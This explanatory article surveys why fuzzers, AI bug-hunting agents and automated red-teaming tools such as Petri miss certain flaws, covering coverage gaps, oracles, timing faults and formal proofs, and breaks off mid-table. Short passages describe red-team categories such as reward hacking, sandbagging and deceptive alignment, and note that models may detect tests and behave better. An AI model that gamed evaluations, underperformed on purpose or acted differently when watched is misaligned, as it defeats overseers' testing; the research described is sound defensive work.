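# Which Flaws AI Adversarial Testers Systematically Miss

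## How adversarial testers work and why they miss flaws

An adversarial tester is a program or AI system that tries to make a target fail, so that people can fix the failure before it does harm. The target may be an AI model or ordinary software, such as a web browser or an image decoder. There are three main kinds of tester. Fuzzers run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for failures. AI agents read code or probe a running system, looking for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Automated red teams search for inputs that make an AI model misbehave.

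Each kind of adversarial tester finds some flaws far more readily than others, so it is hard to interpret a test that finds none. The target may be sound, or the tester may have been unable to detect its flaws. Which explanation is more likely depends on the type of flaw and how the tester works.

### One test of each kind

Fuzzing dates from 1990. A library does nothing until another program calls it, so to fuzz a library that opens image files, a programmer first writes a harness, the code that connects a tester to the part of the target it exercises. This harness passes a string of bytes to the image-opening function. The fuzzer starts with a few valid images, alters some bytes, runs the harness on the result and repeats, often thousands of times a second. Most current fuzzers also track coverage, the share of the program's code that a test has run. When an altered image makes the library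 run code that no earlier image did, the fuzzer keeps that image as a starting point for further alterations. When an image crashes the library, the fuzzer saves it, and the crash becomes a bug report.

Google runs this procedure as a service for open-source software, called OSS-Fuzz. According to Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, developers supply build instructions and harnesses, and OSS-Fuzz regularly rebuilds the software, fuzzes it for around ten minutes a day by default and automatically files a report when something crashes. It also produces daily figures for coverage, meaning how much of the code the inputs have run. In May 2025, they had run 2,335 of 3,046 lines and 139 of 192 functions in Avahi, a program that finds services on a local network. No input had called the other 53 functions, so the fuzzing could not have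 revealed a fault inside them.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, and its tests look more like the work of a human reviewer. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that looks for bugs of every sort, including harmless ones. The agent reads code and its documentation, proposes properties that the code ought to have, and tests them on many generated inputs. When a test fails, the agent considers whether the code or the test is wrong, and it reports a bug if it is confident. In one run, it tested a function in NumPy, a library for numerical computing, that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. These numbers should always be positive, but the agent found negative ones. The researchers traced the error to an unstable calculation and submitted a correction, which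 NumPy's maintainers accepted. A fuzzer that watched only for crashes would have missed the bug, because the function returned normally.

Agents that hunt for security flaws work in much the same way. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 inside a simulated computer with open-source code, debuggers and fuzzers, and gave it no special instructions on how to use them. Some agents are tested without the code and have only the running system, which is called black-box testing, while grey-box testing also lets them read the source. (People who write fuzzers instead use "grey-box" for a fuzzer that steers by partial information such as coverage.) In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six agent systems look for the same 132 flaws under both conditions. Access to the source raised the success rate from 11.11% to 18.06%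 of attempts.

Automated red teaming tests how an AI model behaves. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one model tests another. To test for flattery, for example, a researcher writes a short seed instruction asking whether the target model praises bad work when the user badly wants praise. A second model, the auditor, turns the instruction into a scene, perhaps one in which it plays a user who has quit a job to pursue a hopeless business plan. The auditor talks to the target over several turns, and it can simulate tools or roll the conversation back to try another line. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, lists more than 170 ready-made seeds and a fixed rubric for the judge. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic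 has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The flaws such a tool misses therefore have some practical importance.

### What counts as a failure

Each of these tests needs an oracle, which is a way of recognising that a behaviour is a failure. A fuzzer's oracle is usually the crash. Programmers often strengthen it with sanitizers, which are checks that force a crash when the program misuses memory in a way that would otherwise go unnoticed. In Petri, the oracle is the judge and its rubric, and for the NumPy agent it was a rule about positive numbers.

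Such a rule is an invariant, which a program must always obey, whether or not anyone has written it down. After a sorting function runs, for example, no item in the list may be larger than the one after it. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates rules that every program should follow, such as not corrupting memory, from rules that belong to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Someone can build a memory checker once and use it on thousands of programs, but a tester can't check the voting rule until a person states it or the tester works it out.

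A tester can misjudge what the correct behavior is. The agent that found the NumPy bug also reported that the Easter function in dateutil, a Python library for handling dates, returned days other than Sunday for some years of the Julian calendar. The maintainers rejected this plausible report because the function worked as intended and the odd weekdays came from the difference between calendar systems. An oracle can also be too lenient. In another run, the same agent wrote a test that passed, then noticed on review that the whole test sat inside code that caught every error. Once that code was removed, the test failed and exposed a real bug.

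Before any of this, the designers of a test settle on a threat model, the list of harms, attackers and settings that the test is to cover. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, make theirs explicit. Their system starts from a curated set of prompts, generates variants, sends them to the target and scores each response for six kinds of trouble:

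- reward hacking (gaming the measure of success)
- deceptive alignment (only seeming to share its developers' aims)
- leaking data
- sandbagging (deliberate underperformance)
- misuse of tools
- manipulation of the model's written reasoning

The method counts a category as covered once at least one prompt scores above the category's threshold, and it has to keep its prompts varied so that many versions of one trick are not mistaken for a thorough test. It found 47 validated problems in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while human experts with the same budget found 12. It also covered all six categories on its list, but flattery is not one of them, so even blatant flattery would get no score.

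### From reaching a flaw to reporting it

To expose a flaw within the threat model, a tester must reach the faulty part of the target, trigger the fault, recognise the result as a failure, and report it in a form that someone can act on. The tester attempts none of these steps for a flaw outside the threat model.

A fuzzer can reach a bug, by running the faulty code, without triggering it. Magma, a benchmark for fuzzers, puts real bugs that developers have already fixed back into current versions of open-source programs. A marker beside each bug records when the program runs the faulty code and, separately, when the conditions for the fault hold. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running three fuzzers for 24 hours each on the latest version. Of 127 bugs, the fuzzers reached 77 and triggered 43. The 34 bugs they reached but didn't trigger were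 in code that a coverage report would show as tested. AFL++ triggered 40 bugs, while libFuzzer triggered 10.

Tests can run flawed code without triggering the flaw. Carlini and colleagues' agent found an example in CGIF, a library for GIF images. The library assumed that compressed data would always be smaller than the original, which is nearly always true, and only a very specific sequence of operations breaks the assumption. The researchers point out that tests could run every line and take every branch of CGIF's code and still miss the flaw.

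Flaws can be harder to trigger in an AI model than in an image decoder, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

Whether a bug is recognized depends as much on the tester as on the bug. *Magma* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes detection as a characteristic of the fuzzer, not of the bug. Hazimeh and colleagues add that some malfunctions stay invisible without a specification or a reference version to compare against. Anthropic's researchers roughly measured the effect of not knowing the relevant rule by asking models to find 21 old bugs that break a program's own rules. According to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), an agent reviewing the source code found 11 unaided and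 20 once the researchers told it which rule to check.

Some of that improvement probably comes from the triggering step. A fuzzer tries much the same inputs whatever its oracle, but an agent that does not know the rule has little idea what to try. Yang and colleagues' analysis of 1,353 failed attempts supports this. They attributed 34.59% to the agent's not working out who should be barred from doing what, and another 14.41% to misjudged results, which included dismissing real effects. The four steps are therefore less separate for AI agents than they appear in the list.

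Even after a tester finds a bug, it can get lost in reporting. Maaz and colleagues' agent produced 984 reports in its first round. The researchers checked 50 by hand and judged 56% of them valid and 32% both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. Reviewers can overlook a real bug among so many false alarms. Ranking the reports with a rubric helped, and 86% of the highest-scoring ones were valid. But a real bug with a low score may go unread for a long time.

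### Bad luck and systematic misses

Suppose that a tester has a 0.5 chance of reaching a certain flaw, a 0.2 chance of triggering it once there, a 0.9 chance of recognising the failure and a 0.9 chance of reporting it properly. (These figures are invented.) The chance that a single run gets through all four steps is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081

or 8.1%. Most single runs will miss the flaw, but that is only bad luck, and repetition cures it. The chance that at least one of 30 independent runs succeeds is

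1 − (1 − 0.081)³⁰ ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. Now set the chance of recognising the failure to zero and leave the rest alone. The product is zero, and it stays zero after 30 runs or 30 million. A systematic miss is a failure of this type: one that repeating the same test would not correct.

The regular-expression library of the programming language Rust, which searches text for patterns, provides a real example. An older version sometimes returned the wrong match without crashing. One programmer said in an online discussion that a general-purpose fuzzer had missed the bug because it had no oracle for detecting wrong matches. Running that fuzzer longer would not have helped. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) responded by writing a small fuzzer that compared the library's results with known right answers. It found a different bug in that version first, and then the one in question.

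The calculation assumes that the 30 runs are independent, but runs of one tester usually share a harness, a set of starting inputs and, with AI agents, a model. Suppose the 0.5 means that half of the harnesses a programmer might write lead to the faulty code, and all 30 runs use the same harness. A single run still succeeds 8.1% of the time on average, so one result is not enough to tell whether the runs are independent. With a good harness, 30 runs are almost certain to find the flaw (99.5%), and with a bad one they never will, so the overall chance is about 50%, not 92%.

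It is also hard to prove from failed runs alone that a tester has no chance of finding a flaw. The tester in the first example would find nothing in thirty straight runs about 8% of the time, and by the usual 95% standard, thirty such failures rule out only chances above roughly one in ten per run. To call a miss systematic with any confidence, one needs to know the cause, such as a missing oracle or a function that the harness never calls.

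Yang and colleagues ran something close to this experiment. They took ten flaws that none of their six systems had found, added two newer models, and raised the limits from 20 minutes and $5 per attempt to 60 minutes and $50. Of 160 scheduled attempts, 8 succeeded, and the model providers' safeguards blocked 21. Five of the eight successes fitted within the old limits, which suggests that some of the original failures were bad luck, although four of the eight came from a model that was not in the original test. The systems still missed seven of the ten flaws. Bad luck probably explains a minority of the original failures, but a couple of attempts per system on each flaw is too few to say how small a minority.

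### Counting what testers miss

Nobody can directly count undiscovered flaws, so researchers look for cases where they already know which flaws exist or will find out later.

The simplest way to measure what testers miss is to plant flaws and count how many they find. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tested this approach by running eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using over 80 years of processor time. Together, the fuzzers found all 106 bugs planted in one pattern-matching library. The test programs also contained 50 real bugs from public vulnerability records, and the fuzzers found none of them. This is probably because the planted bugs were close to the path that ordinary inputs take through a program, and the real ones were not. A high score on planted bugs may therefore be weak evidence that a fuzzer can find real ones.

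Planted bugs can also overstate how much testers miss. In an image decoder, the fuzzers found only 1 of 97 planted bugs, but the injection method had placed those bugs at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached, without checking that any input could trigger them. Some may be impossible to trigger, so they shouldn't be counted as misses.

Researchers also plant flaws in AI models. Anthropic reports that a red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 behaviours implanted in test models. Ten is a small sample, and the result does not show whether implanted behaviours are easier to find than those that arise by accident in training. Experience with fuzzers gives reason to suspect that they are.

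Putting old flaws back into newer code, as Magma does, makes the flaws realistic because developers made these mistakes by accident, but it brings other biases. Bundt and colleagues warn that known bugs may favour the method that first found them, so fuzzers will look good on a collection if they discovered most of its bugs. Some old bugs may also no longer work in new code. Of the 118 bugs in the original Magma, only 45% came with an input that was shown to trigger them.

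An AI model may also have read about the bug before the test. Anthropic's researchers checked for this by asking each model about the 21 bugs without showing it the source code. Yang and colleagues disguised the software, because recognisable names raised the scores considerably. People who build testers may likewise know about a bug beforehand. matklad says that writing a fuzzer to find a bug one already knows about is very weak evidence for fuzzing, and thinks the unexpected second bug is somewhat stronger evidence.

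Scoring testers on old flaws can also make them look worse than they are. Yang and colleagues gave credit only for the target flaw. In one task, GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects in the software, but the attempt counted as a failure because none of them was the target.

Later discoveries avoid most of these problems because nobody chose the flaws in advance. If a new tester finds a bug in code that an old tester has worked on for years, the old tester missed it. By February 2026, Carlini and colleagues had validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Some had gone undetected for decades in projects that fuzzers had tested for millions of processor hours.

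This is strong evidence that fuzzers had missed flaws, but we can't calculate a rate from it, because the count leaves out flaws that both testers missed. The team also concentrated the newer tester on memory corruption, because a crash makes it easy to confirm, so we can learn almost nothing from their total about errors that leave a program running. An individual bug may be more useful to a developer than the total. matklad advises treating any bug that escapes as a bug in the fuzzer and, before fixing the program, changing the fuzzer so that it would find this bug and others like it.

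The remaining approach is to run two testers on the same target and compare what they find, which can also help estimate the flaws that neither has found. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, with BigSleep, an AI agent. Google runs both on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. Which tester found more depends on what one counts. Between April and September 2026, BigSleep filed more bug reports, 441 against 316, but Fuzzilli led by 178 to 95 among reports marked as vulnerabilities. After Groß removed duplicates and reports that had led to no fix, BigSleep was ahead again, by 45 to 37.

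The overlap between the two systems is just as hard to measure. They shared 25% of their finds in the bug records, but roughly 60% in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. Groß notes that the records tend to understate the overlap. This could happen because once one system reports a flaw and a developer fixes it, the other system can no longer find it. The flaw then appears in the records as a miss for the second system, which may only have been slower.

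## Crashes and memory errors, found and missed

A program crashes when it stops abnormally before finishing its work. A memory error is a read or write outside the memory the program is allowed to use at that moment. In a buffer overflow, for example, the program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, and in a use-after-free it keeps using a block it has already freed. An attacker who controls the data involved can sometimes use such an error to read secrets or take over the program. AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, stops the program when it detects a memory error.

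Crashes and memory errors suit automated testing unusually well because the same oracle works for every program and anyone can check a report by rerunning the input that caused the crash.

AI agents benefit from this as much as fuzzers do. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that in early trials, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read code and raised too many false alarms to be used at scale. Mozilla's newer system writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug, so it can discard those it fails to reproduce. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), who maintains radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, describes receiving 372 reports from Anthropic's scanning service in late 2026, after years of fuzzing the code. Each report came with a crash log, and pancake reports finding no false positives among them. Maaz and colleagues' agent, which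 had to infer what each program was supposed to do, raised far more false alarms.

### What OSS-Fuzz finds

Bug reports from OSS-Fuzz become public after a delay, and researchers have studied them for years. The older studies show what fuzzers found before AI agents joined the search. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, collected 23,907 bugs from 316 projects, reported between May 2016 and October 2020. About nine-tenths of them fall into four groups:

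| Type of fault | Share of bugs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts, exhausted memory, use of empty pointers, stack overflows, memory leaks, aborts | 52% | The program stops or slows down |
| Integer overflows, failed assertions, undefined shifts, divisions by zero | 23% | Unintended logic, with varying harm |
| Reads past a buffer, reads of freed or uninitialised memory | 14% | Secrets leak |
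| Writes past a buffer | 2% | Data corruption, or an attacker running code |

More than half of these bugs could do little except stop or slow a program, while the most dangerous group in the table contained 438 bugs. A long list of fuzzer finds may therefore include few serious ones. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) collected 44,102 OSS-Fuzz issues for *What Happens When We Fuzz?* and report that OSS-Fuzz itself labelled 21% of the bugs as security-related.

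Keller and colleagues also found that 9.2% of fuzzer findings resembled vulnerabilities that the same projects had published. Ding and Le Goues found that people rarely file a public vulnerability record for a bug from OSS-Fuzz, so the published lists consist largely of flaws found in other ways, and the 9.2% is not a detection rate. The low figure still suggests that fuzzers tend to find different flaws than other tools and people do.

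The two studies measured the time to detection differently and got very different results. Ding and Le Goues used the issue tracker's dates and found a median of five days to detection. Keller and colleagues traced about 8,000 bugs back to the code change that probably introduced them and found a median lifespan of 324 days, although developers usually dealt with a bug within two days of its detection. Many bugs had evidently been in the code long before a fuzzer could find them.

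Shirai and colleagues reached a compatible result from about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects, each with at least 365 coverage measurements. Many bugs already existed when a project joined OSS-Fuzz, and the early sessions found them at a high rate. Coverage kept growing afterwards, and fuzzing was more likely to find bugs when coverage had risen or fallen. Either change can mean that developers have just changed the code. If the code and harness have not changed, a month without new bugs is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound, because the fuzzer may have already found what it can from its starting point.

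OSS-Fuzz also loses some crashes after a fuzzer has caused them. It usually ignores a crash it can't reproduce, unless the crash keeps happening. Ding and Le Goues still classed 13% of the reported bugs as flaky, meaning the saved input did not reliably reproduce the crash. Developers had left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. Some flaky bugs may not be faults in the software, since a busy machine can make a test time out.

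Another 11% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz checked for this problem were "fuzz blockers", which crash the program so often that the fuzzer rarely reaches the code behind them. Until someone fixes a blocker, it hides any bugs in that code.

### Firefox after years of fuzzing

Mozilla and outside researchers had fuzzed Firefox heavily for years, so it is a good place to look for bugs that fuzzers miss. In April 2026, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 security bugs that it had found using Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. It rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated another 80 moderate, because the victim would have to take unusual and complex steps to trigger them, and 11 low.

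Mozilla rates a bug high based on symptoms such as a use-after-free reported by AddressSanitizer, and it generally doesn't build an attack to test whether the bug can be exploited. The 180 bugs rated high are memory errors and similar faults that look dangerous, and most would need to be combined with other bugs to compromise the browser. Mozilla's total, like Carlini and colleagues', is therefore weak evidence about flaws that leave a program running.

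Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Of another 111, roughly a third, or about 37, were found by fuzzing and other techniques that did not use the new AI system. These numbers exaggerate the difference between the methods, because the fuzzers had already had years to find the bugs they are good at finding, while the AI system was searching a large backlog for the first time. Groß's comparison of a fuzzer and an AI agent on Chrome's JavaScript engine gave a much closer result.

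Mozilla published a sample of twelve reports, which show more about why bugs survived than the totals do. Mozilla calls its selection somewhat arbitrary, so we can't use it to estimate how common each cause is.

Fuzzers missed one bug for years in the code that lays out HTML tables, even though an extremely small test case triggers it. A field in that code could hold numbers only up to 65,535, and a table with more rows than that could overflow it if the page also used one special cell setting. Mozilla doesn't explain why fuzzers missed the bug, but coverage guidance probably gave little help. Each added row runs the same code as the row before, so it produces no new coverage that would lead a fuzzer to keep the longer table and build on it.

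Other bugs needed several unlikely conditions at once. A 15-year-old fault in the handling of the `<legend>` element, which puts a caption on part of a form, appeared only when edge cases in distant parts of the browser coincided. These included a limit on nested function calls and the process that frees unused memory. Random changes to a web page might produce any one of these conditions, but are far less likely to produce all of them together in the right arrangement.

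Some bugs depended on input from outside the web page. One required a user to choose a colour, which an automated test could not do, so the model altered the browser to simulate the choice. Another depended on how a name server replied to Firefox, so the model intercepted the relevant function calls to simulate the server. A fuzzer that supplies only web pages could not provide either input.

Several of the twelve bugs allowed an escape from the sandbox. Firefox handles web content in a restricted process and keeps powerful operations in a separate parent process. To test the boundary between them, a tester must assume that an attacker already controls the restricted process and can send the parent messages that ordinary Firefox would never send. Mozilla let the model rewrite the restricted process for these tests. According to Mozilla, such bugs are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing, and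 some in the sample also depend on timing.

The model's failed attacks were also useful to Mozilla. Mozilla had earlier frozen certain shared JavaScript objects in the parent process, after researchers escaped the sandbox by tampering with them. The logs showed that the model tried the same route many times and that the new design stopped it. This is better evidence than a test that simply finds no flaws, because Mozilla could see which attack the model had tried and why it had failed.

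### Code that no harness runs

In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, the software that many Linux desktops use to play media files and make thumbnails of them. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* attributes the missed flaws to low coverage. GStreamer had two active harnesses, which ran about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139. GitHub does not report how many of the 29 flaws were in the other 81% of GStreamer's code.

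Coverage figures reveal low coverage, but they can leave out code that users run. Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, looked much better tested, with 16 harnesses and coverage of around 60%, but that figure included only the code someone had chosen to measure. The fuzzer received no coverage feedback from several of the libraries that Poppler depends on. The build also left out DjVuLibre, which reads an older document format, even though Ubuntu's document viewers came with it by default. DjVuLibre contained a critical vulnerability that let an attacker take over a computer once the user opened a malicious file.

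In 2025, after more than three years of continuous fuzzing, researchers were still reporting new vulnerabilities in Exiv2, which reads and writes the information attached to photographs. GitHub attributes this to the neglect of encoders, which write files. People who fuzz media software concentrate on decoders because a decoder is the first thing to handle a stranger's file. But encoders are riskier than the usual threat model assumes, since a website that converts or resizes uploaded pictures may run one on data that an attacker has supplied.

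A harness that works well today may also become less effective as the program it tests changes. In *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2025) tracked 29,019 harness versions across 433 OSS-Fuzz projects. Average coverage stayed fairly stable even when nobody updated the harness, partly because old harnesses often reach newly added code. The researchers had expected a steady decline. About 5% of harness versions had lost a meaningful share of their coverage after half a year. This comparison left out harnesses that no longer built, so it understates the total loss.

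The minority that do decay can stay ineffective for a long time. Fuzzing of the data-transfer tool curl was ineffective for around a year, from late 2022 to early 2024, because OpenSSL, which curl uses for encryption, no longer built correctly in the fuzzing environment. Some of curl's harnesses still worked, so the overall build did not fail. Görz and colleagues found 28 projects whose harnesses seemed ineffective, in some cases apparently without the maintainers' knowledge.

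OSS-Fuzz also found bugs at a higher rate in projects with more coverage. It found one bug for every 14,474 changed lines of code in projects with less than 35% coverage and one for every 3,985 in the others, a rate about 3.6 times as high. Well-covered projects may differ in other ways, but bursts of new bugs also followed increases in coverage within projects, so coverage itself is more likely to be part of the cause. The advantage levelled off above 35%, and projects with more than 50% coverage did no better.

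A coverage percentage can be misleadingly low or high. In 2021, one 255-line project seemed to lose 93 percentage points of coverage when its report began to include 42,000 lines from outside libraries, though the fuzzing of its own code may not have changed. A misleadingly high percentage is more dangerous. Suppose a fuzzer's starting inputs run 80% of a program's code, but the program rejects any input with a wrong checksum. The program will then reject nearly every input the fuzzer alters. The coverage report will still show 80%, although the fuzzer is testing almost nothing beyond its starting inputs.

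### Covered code that never gets the right value

Many faults in covered code appear only when a variable takes a particular value. GitHub illustrates this with a small web-server function that divides by a number calculated from the user's request. For exactly one value of a field in the request, the divisor is zero and the server stops. The fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without a crash, because once the line has run, nothing steers the fuzzer toward that value.

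A flaw in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images, had the same cause and much worse consequences. Chrome and Safari both use the library, and attackers exploited the flaw before libwebp's developers knew of it. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing libwebp without finding it. In SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, the lead developer of the fuzzer AFL++ found that two of the library's seven harnesses could trigger the crash when given the right file, which was only 236 bytes long.

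A file that would trigger the libwebp bug was hard to find. WebP images contain tables that tell the decoder how to unpack the data, and libwebp reserved a fixed amount of memory for them. An attacker could choose tables that needed slightly more. Tables that fit caused no error, and the decoder rejected much larger ones as invalid. The developer estimated that a fuzzer would have to guess about 20 bytes, with no feedback to show that it was getting closer.

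A rough calculation shows what that lack of feedback costs. If each correct byte opened up new code, the fuzzer could keep it and move on to the next. At an average of 256 guesses per byte, it would need about

20 × 256 = 5,120

well-aimed guesses, or a few seconds' work. Without any feedback it has to get all 20 right at once, and the number of combinations is

256²⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁴⁸

At 10,000 attempts a second, trying every combination would take more than 10³⁶ years. More than one combination may work, which would shorten the search, but hardly by enough to make it practical. Although any run could succeed, the miss is in practice systematic rather than bad luck.

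SRLabs tested this with an experiment that favored the fuzzer. The developer limited coverage tracking to functions on the path to the fault and ran AFL++ in many configurations for three days without finding a crash. When he added a starting file that already contained two-thirds of the required tables, AFL++ still took about 40 hours to find a crash. An earlier version of the article had reported that fuzzing found the flaw, but the developer withdrew the claim after discovering that a partly corrupted file had accidentally got into the starting set. This mistake is easy to make when testing a tool on a known bug, and it can make a near-impossible search look successful.

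Better guidance helps fuzzers find some of these faults. For example, a fuzzer can track the values used in a division and count new ranges of values as progress, just as it does new code. GitHub's researcher recommends this only for a few well-chosen variables, because the number of possible values soon becomes unmanageable. Some fuzzers can also record the order in which a program runs its parts. This helps because ordinary coverage can look identical for two orders that leave the program in quite different states.

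Fuzzers also limit the size and running time of each input, so they miss some faults that need larger inputs or more time. AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, caps each input at 1 MB by default, but one flaw in libxml2, a library for reading XML documents, needs an input of more than 2 GB. A typical fuzzer runs each input for between 1 and 10 milliseconds, but a flaw in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger because a counter had to go up about four billion times before it wrapped round to zero.

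### Proving that a harness cannot crash

The libwebp investigation suggested that only formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program can do, would have been likely to reveal the flaw. At the time, formal verification took too much expert labour for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to write such proofs for 123 of the libraries in OSS-Fuzz.

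They started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a precise statement about the compiled program. An entry point here is the function in a harness that receives the fuzzer's input. For each of the 239 entry points, the statement has roughly this form:

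for every input shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion

A fuzzer checks this only for the inputs it tries. The proof covers every possible input, and the number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, verified them. Rocq rejects a proof with a faulty step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

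When a proof fails because the statement is false, the point of failure often leads to a bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and patched hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, another library for reading XML. This may be the clearest evidence so far of how much fuzzers miss in code they can reach. The proofs used the fuzzers' own harnesses, so a missing harness can't explain why fuzzing missed bugs in the code being proved. Where Claude had to patch a library, the proof applies only to the patched version, and people who run an older copy still have the bug.

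A proof of this kind would cover the libwebp flaw, since the file that triggers the crash is tiny and two existing harnesses could process it. It would not cover GStreamer code that no harness calls, or the libxml2 flaw, which needs an input far above the 64 MB limit. A program can also exit normally after producing the wrong output, so an image decoder that turned every picture upside down could satisfy the statement. Proving that the output is right takes a separate specification. Claude produced one such proof, for the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code.

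The proof also depends on a model of the machine. Anthropic's proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design, with all their libraries built in and a fixed memory budget. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load the standard C library separately. A fault in the source code will often show up on every processor, so the proofs are informative about those versions too, but they can't rule out an error that arises only when a compiler translates the code for x86.

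*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that follows an x86 Linux program from start to finish. The program uses glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, which makes the proof much harder. For example, a routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simpler RISC-V set-up and 316 in the version that Leip had to verify. The proof assumes one particular processor and does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's main code runs.

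kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a direct test of how much can go wrong outside what a proof covers. AI agents had written a compression library in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and had proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A Claude agent then ran several fuzzers on the code, with the proofs removed so that they would not discourage it. After 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code.

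It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that reads archive files, where a false file size could make the program run out of memory. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on and that was assumed correct in the proofs. Anthropic's approach narrows the gap left by the unchecked runtime because it examines the compiled program, including the runtime code built into it.

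Anthropic's proofs and Leip's both assume a single-threaded program, so neither method yet covers memory errors that appear only when concurrent operations run in a particular order.

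## Faults that depend on timing

A race condition is a fault that appears only when concurrent operations (ones that overlap in time) happen in a particular order. For example, two customers may use a website at once, or a program may run two threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side) that share memory.

Suppose a bank account holds $100 and two requests to withdraw $80 arrive together. The bank's program handles each request in two steps. It checks that the balance is large enough, then pays out the money and records the new balance. The following order goes wrong:

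| Step | First withdrawal | Second withdrawal | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the balance, sees $100 | | $100 |
| 2 | | Checks the balance, sees $100 | $100 |
| 3 | Pays $80, records $20 | | $20 |
| 4 | | Pays $80, records $20 | $20 |

The bank has now paid out $160 from an account that held $100. The usual remedy is a lock, which makes one withdrawal wait until the other has finished both steps.

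These four steps can happen in six orders, and four of them cause the fault. A tester that chose an order at random would find the fault within a few tries, but in practice the orders are far from equally likely. If 10 microseconds pass between the check and the payment, and the two requests arrive at random moments within the same second, the chance that they overlap is about 1 in 50,000. A test that tries 1,000 such pairs has roughly a 2% chance of exposing the fault, while a bank that handles a million such pairs a day would see it about 20 times a day. Code coverage does little to help a fuzzer find the fault, because the faulty orders run the same lines of code as the safe ones.

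A race differs from an ordinary logic error, which needs no special timing. If the program never checked the balance, a single withdrawal of $120 would expose the mistake. Races also differ from timing side channels, which let someone learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. For example, a password check that stops at the first wrong character always gives the correct answer, but it takes slightly longer when more of the guess is right.

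### Spotting a race and making it happen

AI agents can be good at spotting races by reading code. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) tested them on Windows services, giving them only the compiled programs. Many clients can call these services at once, and each service has to protect its own shared data, so a function that replaces shared data without taking a lock probably contains a race. Of 64 vulnerable functions, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 61 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49. The best conventional analysis program found at most 35 and raised many false alarms.

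Triggering the races was much harder. The researchers also asked Codex and Claude Code for a test program that would crash the service under a debugger, but neither produced one that worked. The researchers' own agent, which had specialised tools for exploring and debugging Windows programs, succeeded in 67.5% of cases. Codex and Claude Code became competitive once they had the same tools, so the models' reasoning was probably not the main obstacle. A system like Mozilla's, which discards suspected bugs it can't reproduce, would have discarded all 61 that Codex found.

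In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the triggering step alone. They gave agents the official fixes for 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked them to trigger each flaw in an unfixed version. The fix shows roughly where the flaw is, so most of the remaining work is triggering it.

| Model | Races triggered | Other flaws triggered |
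|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 7 of 24 (29.2%) | 49 of 76 (64.5%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

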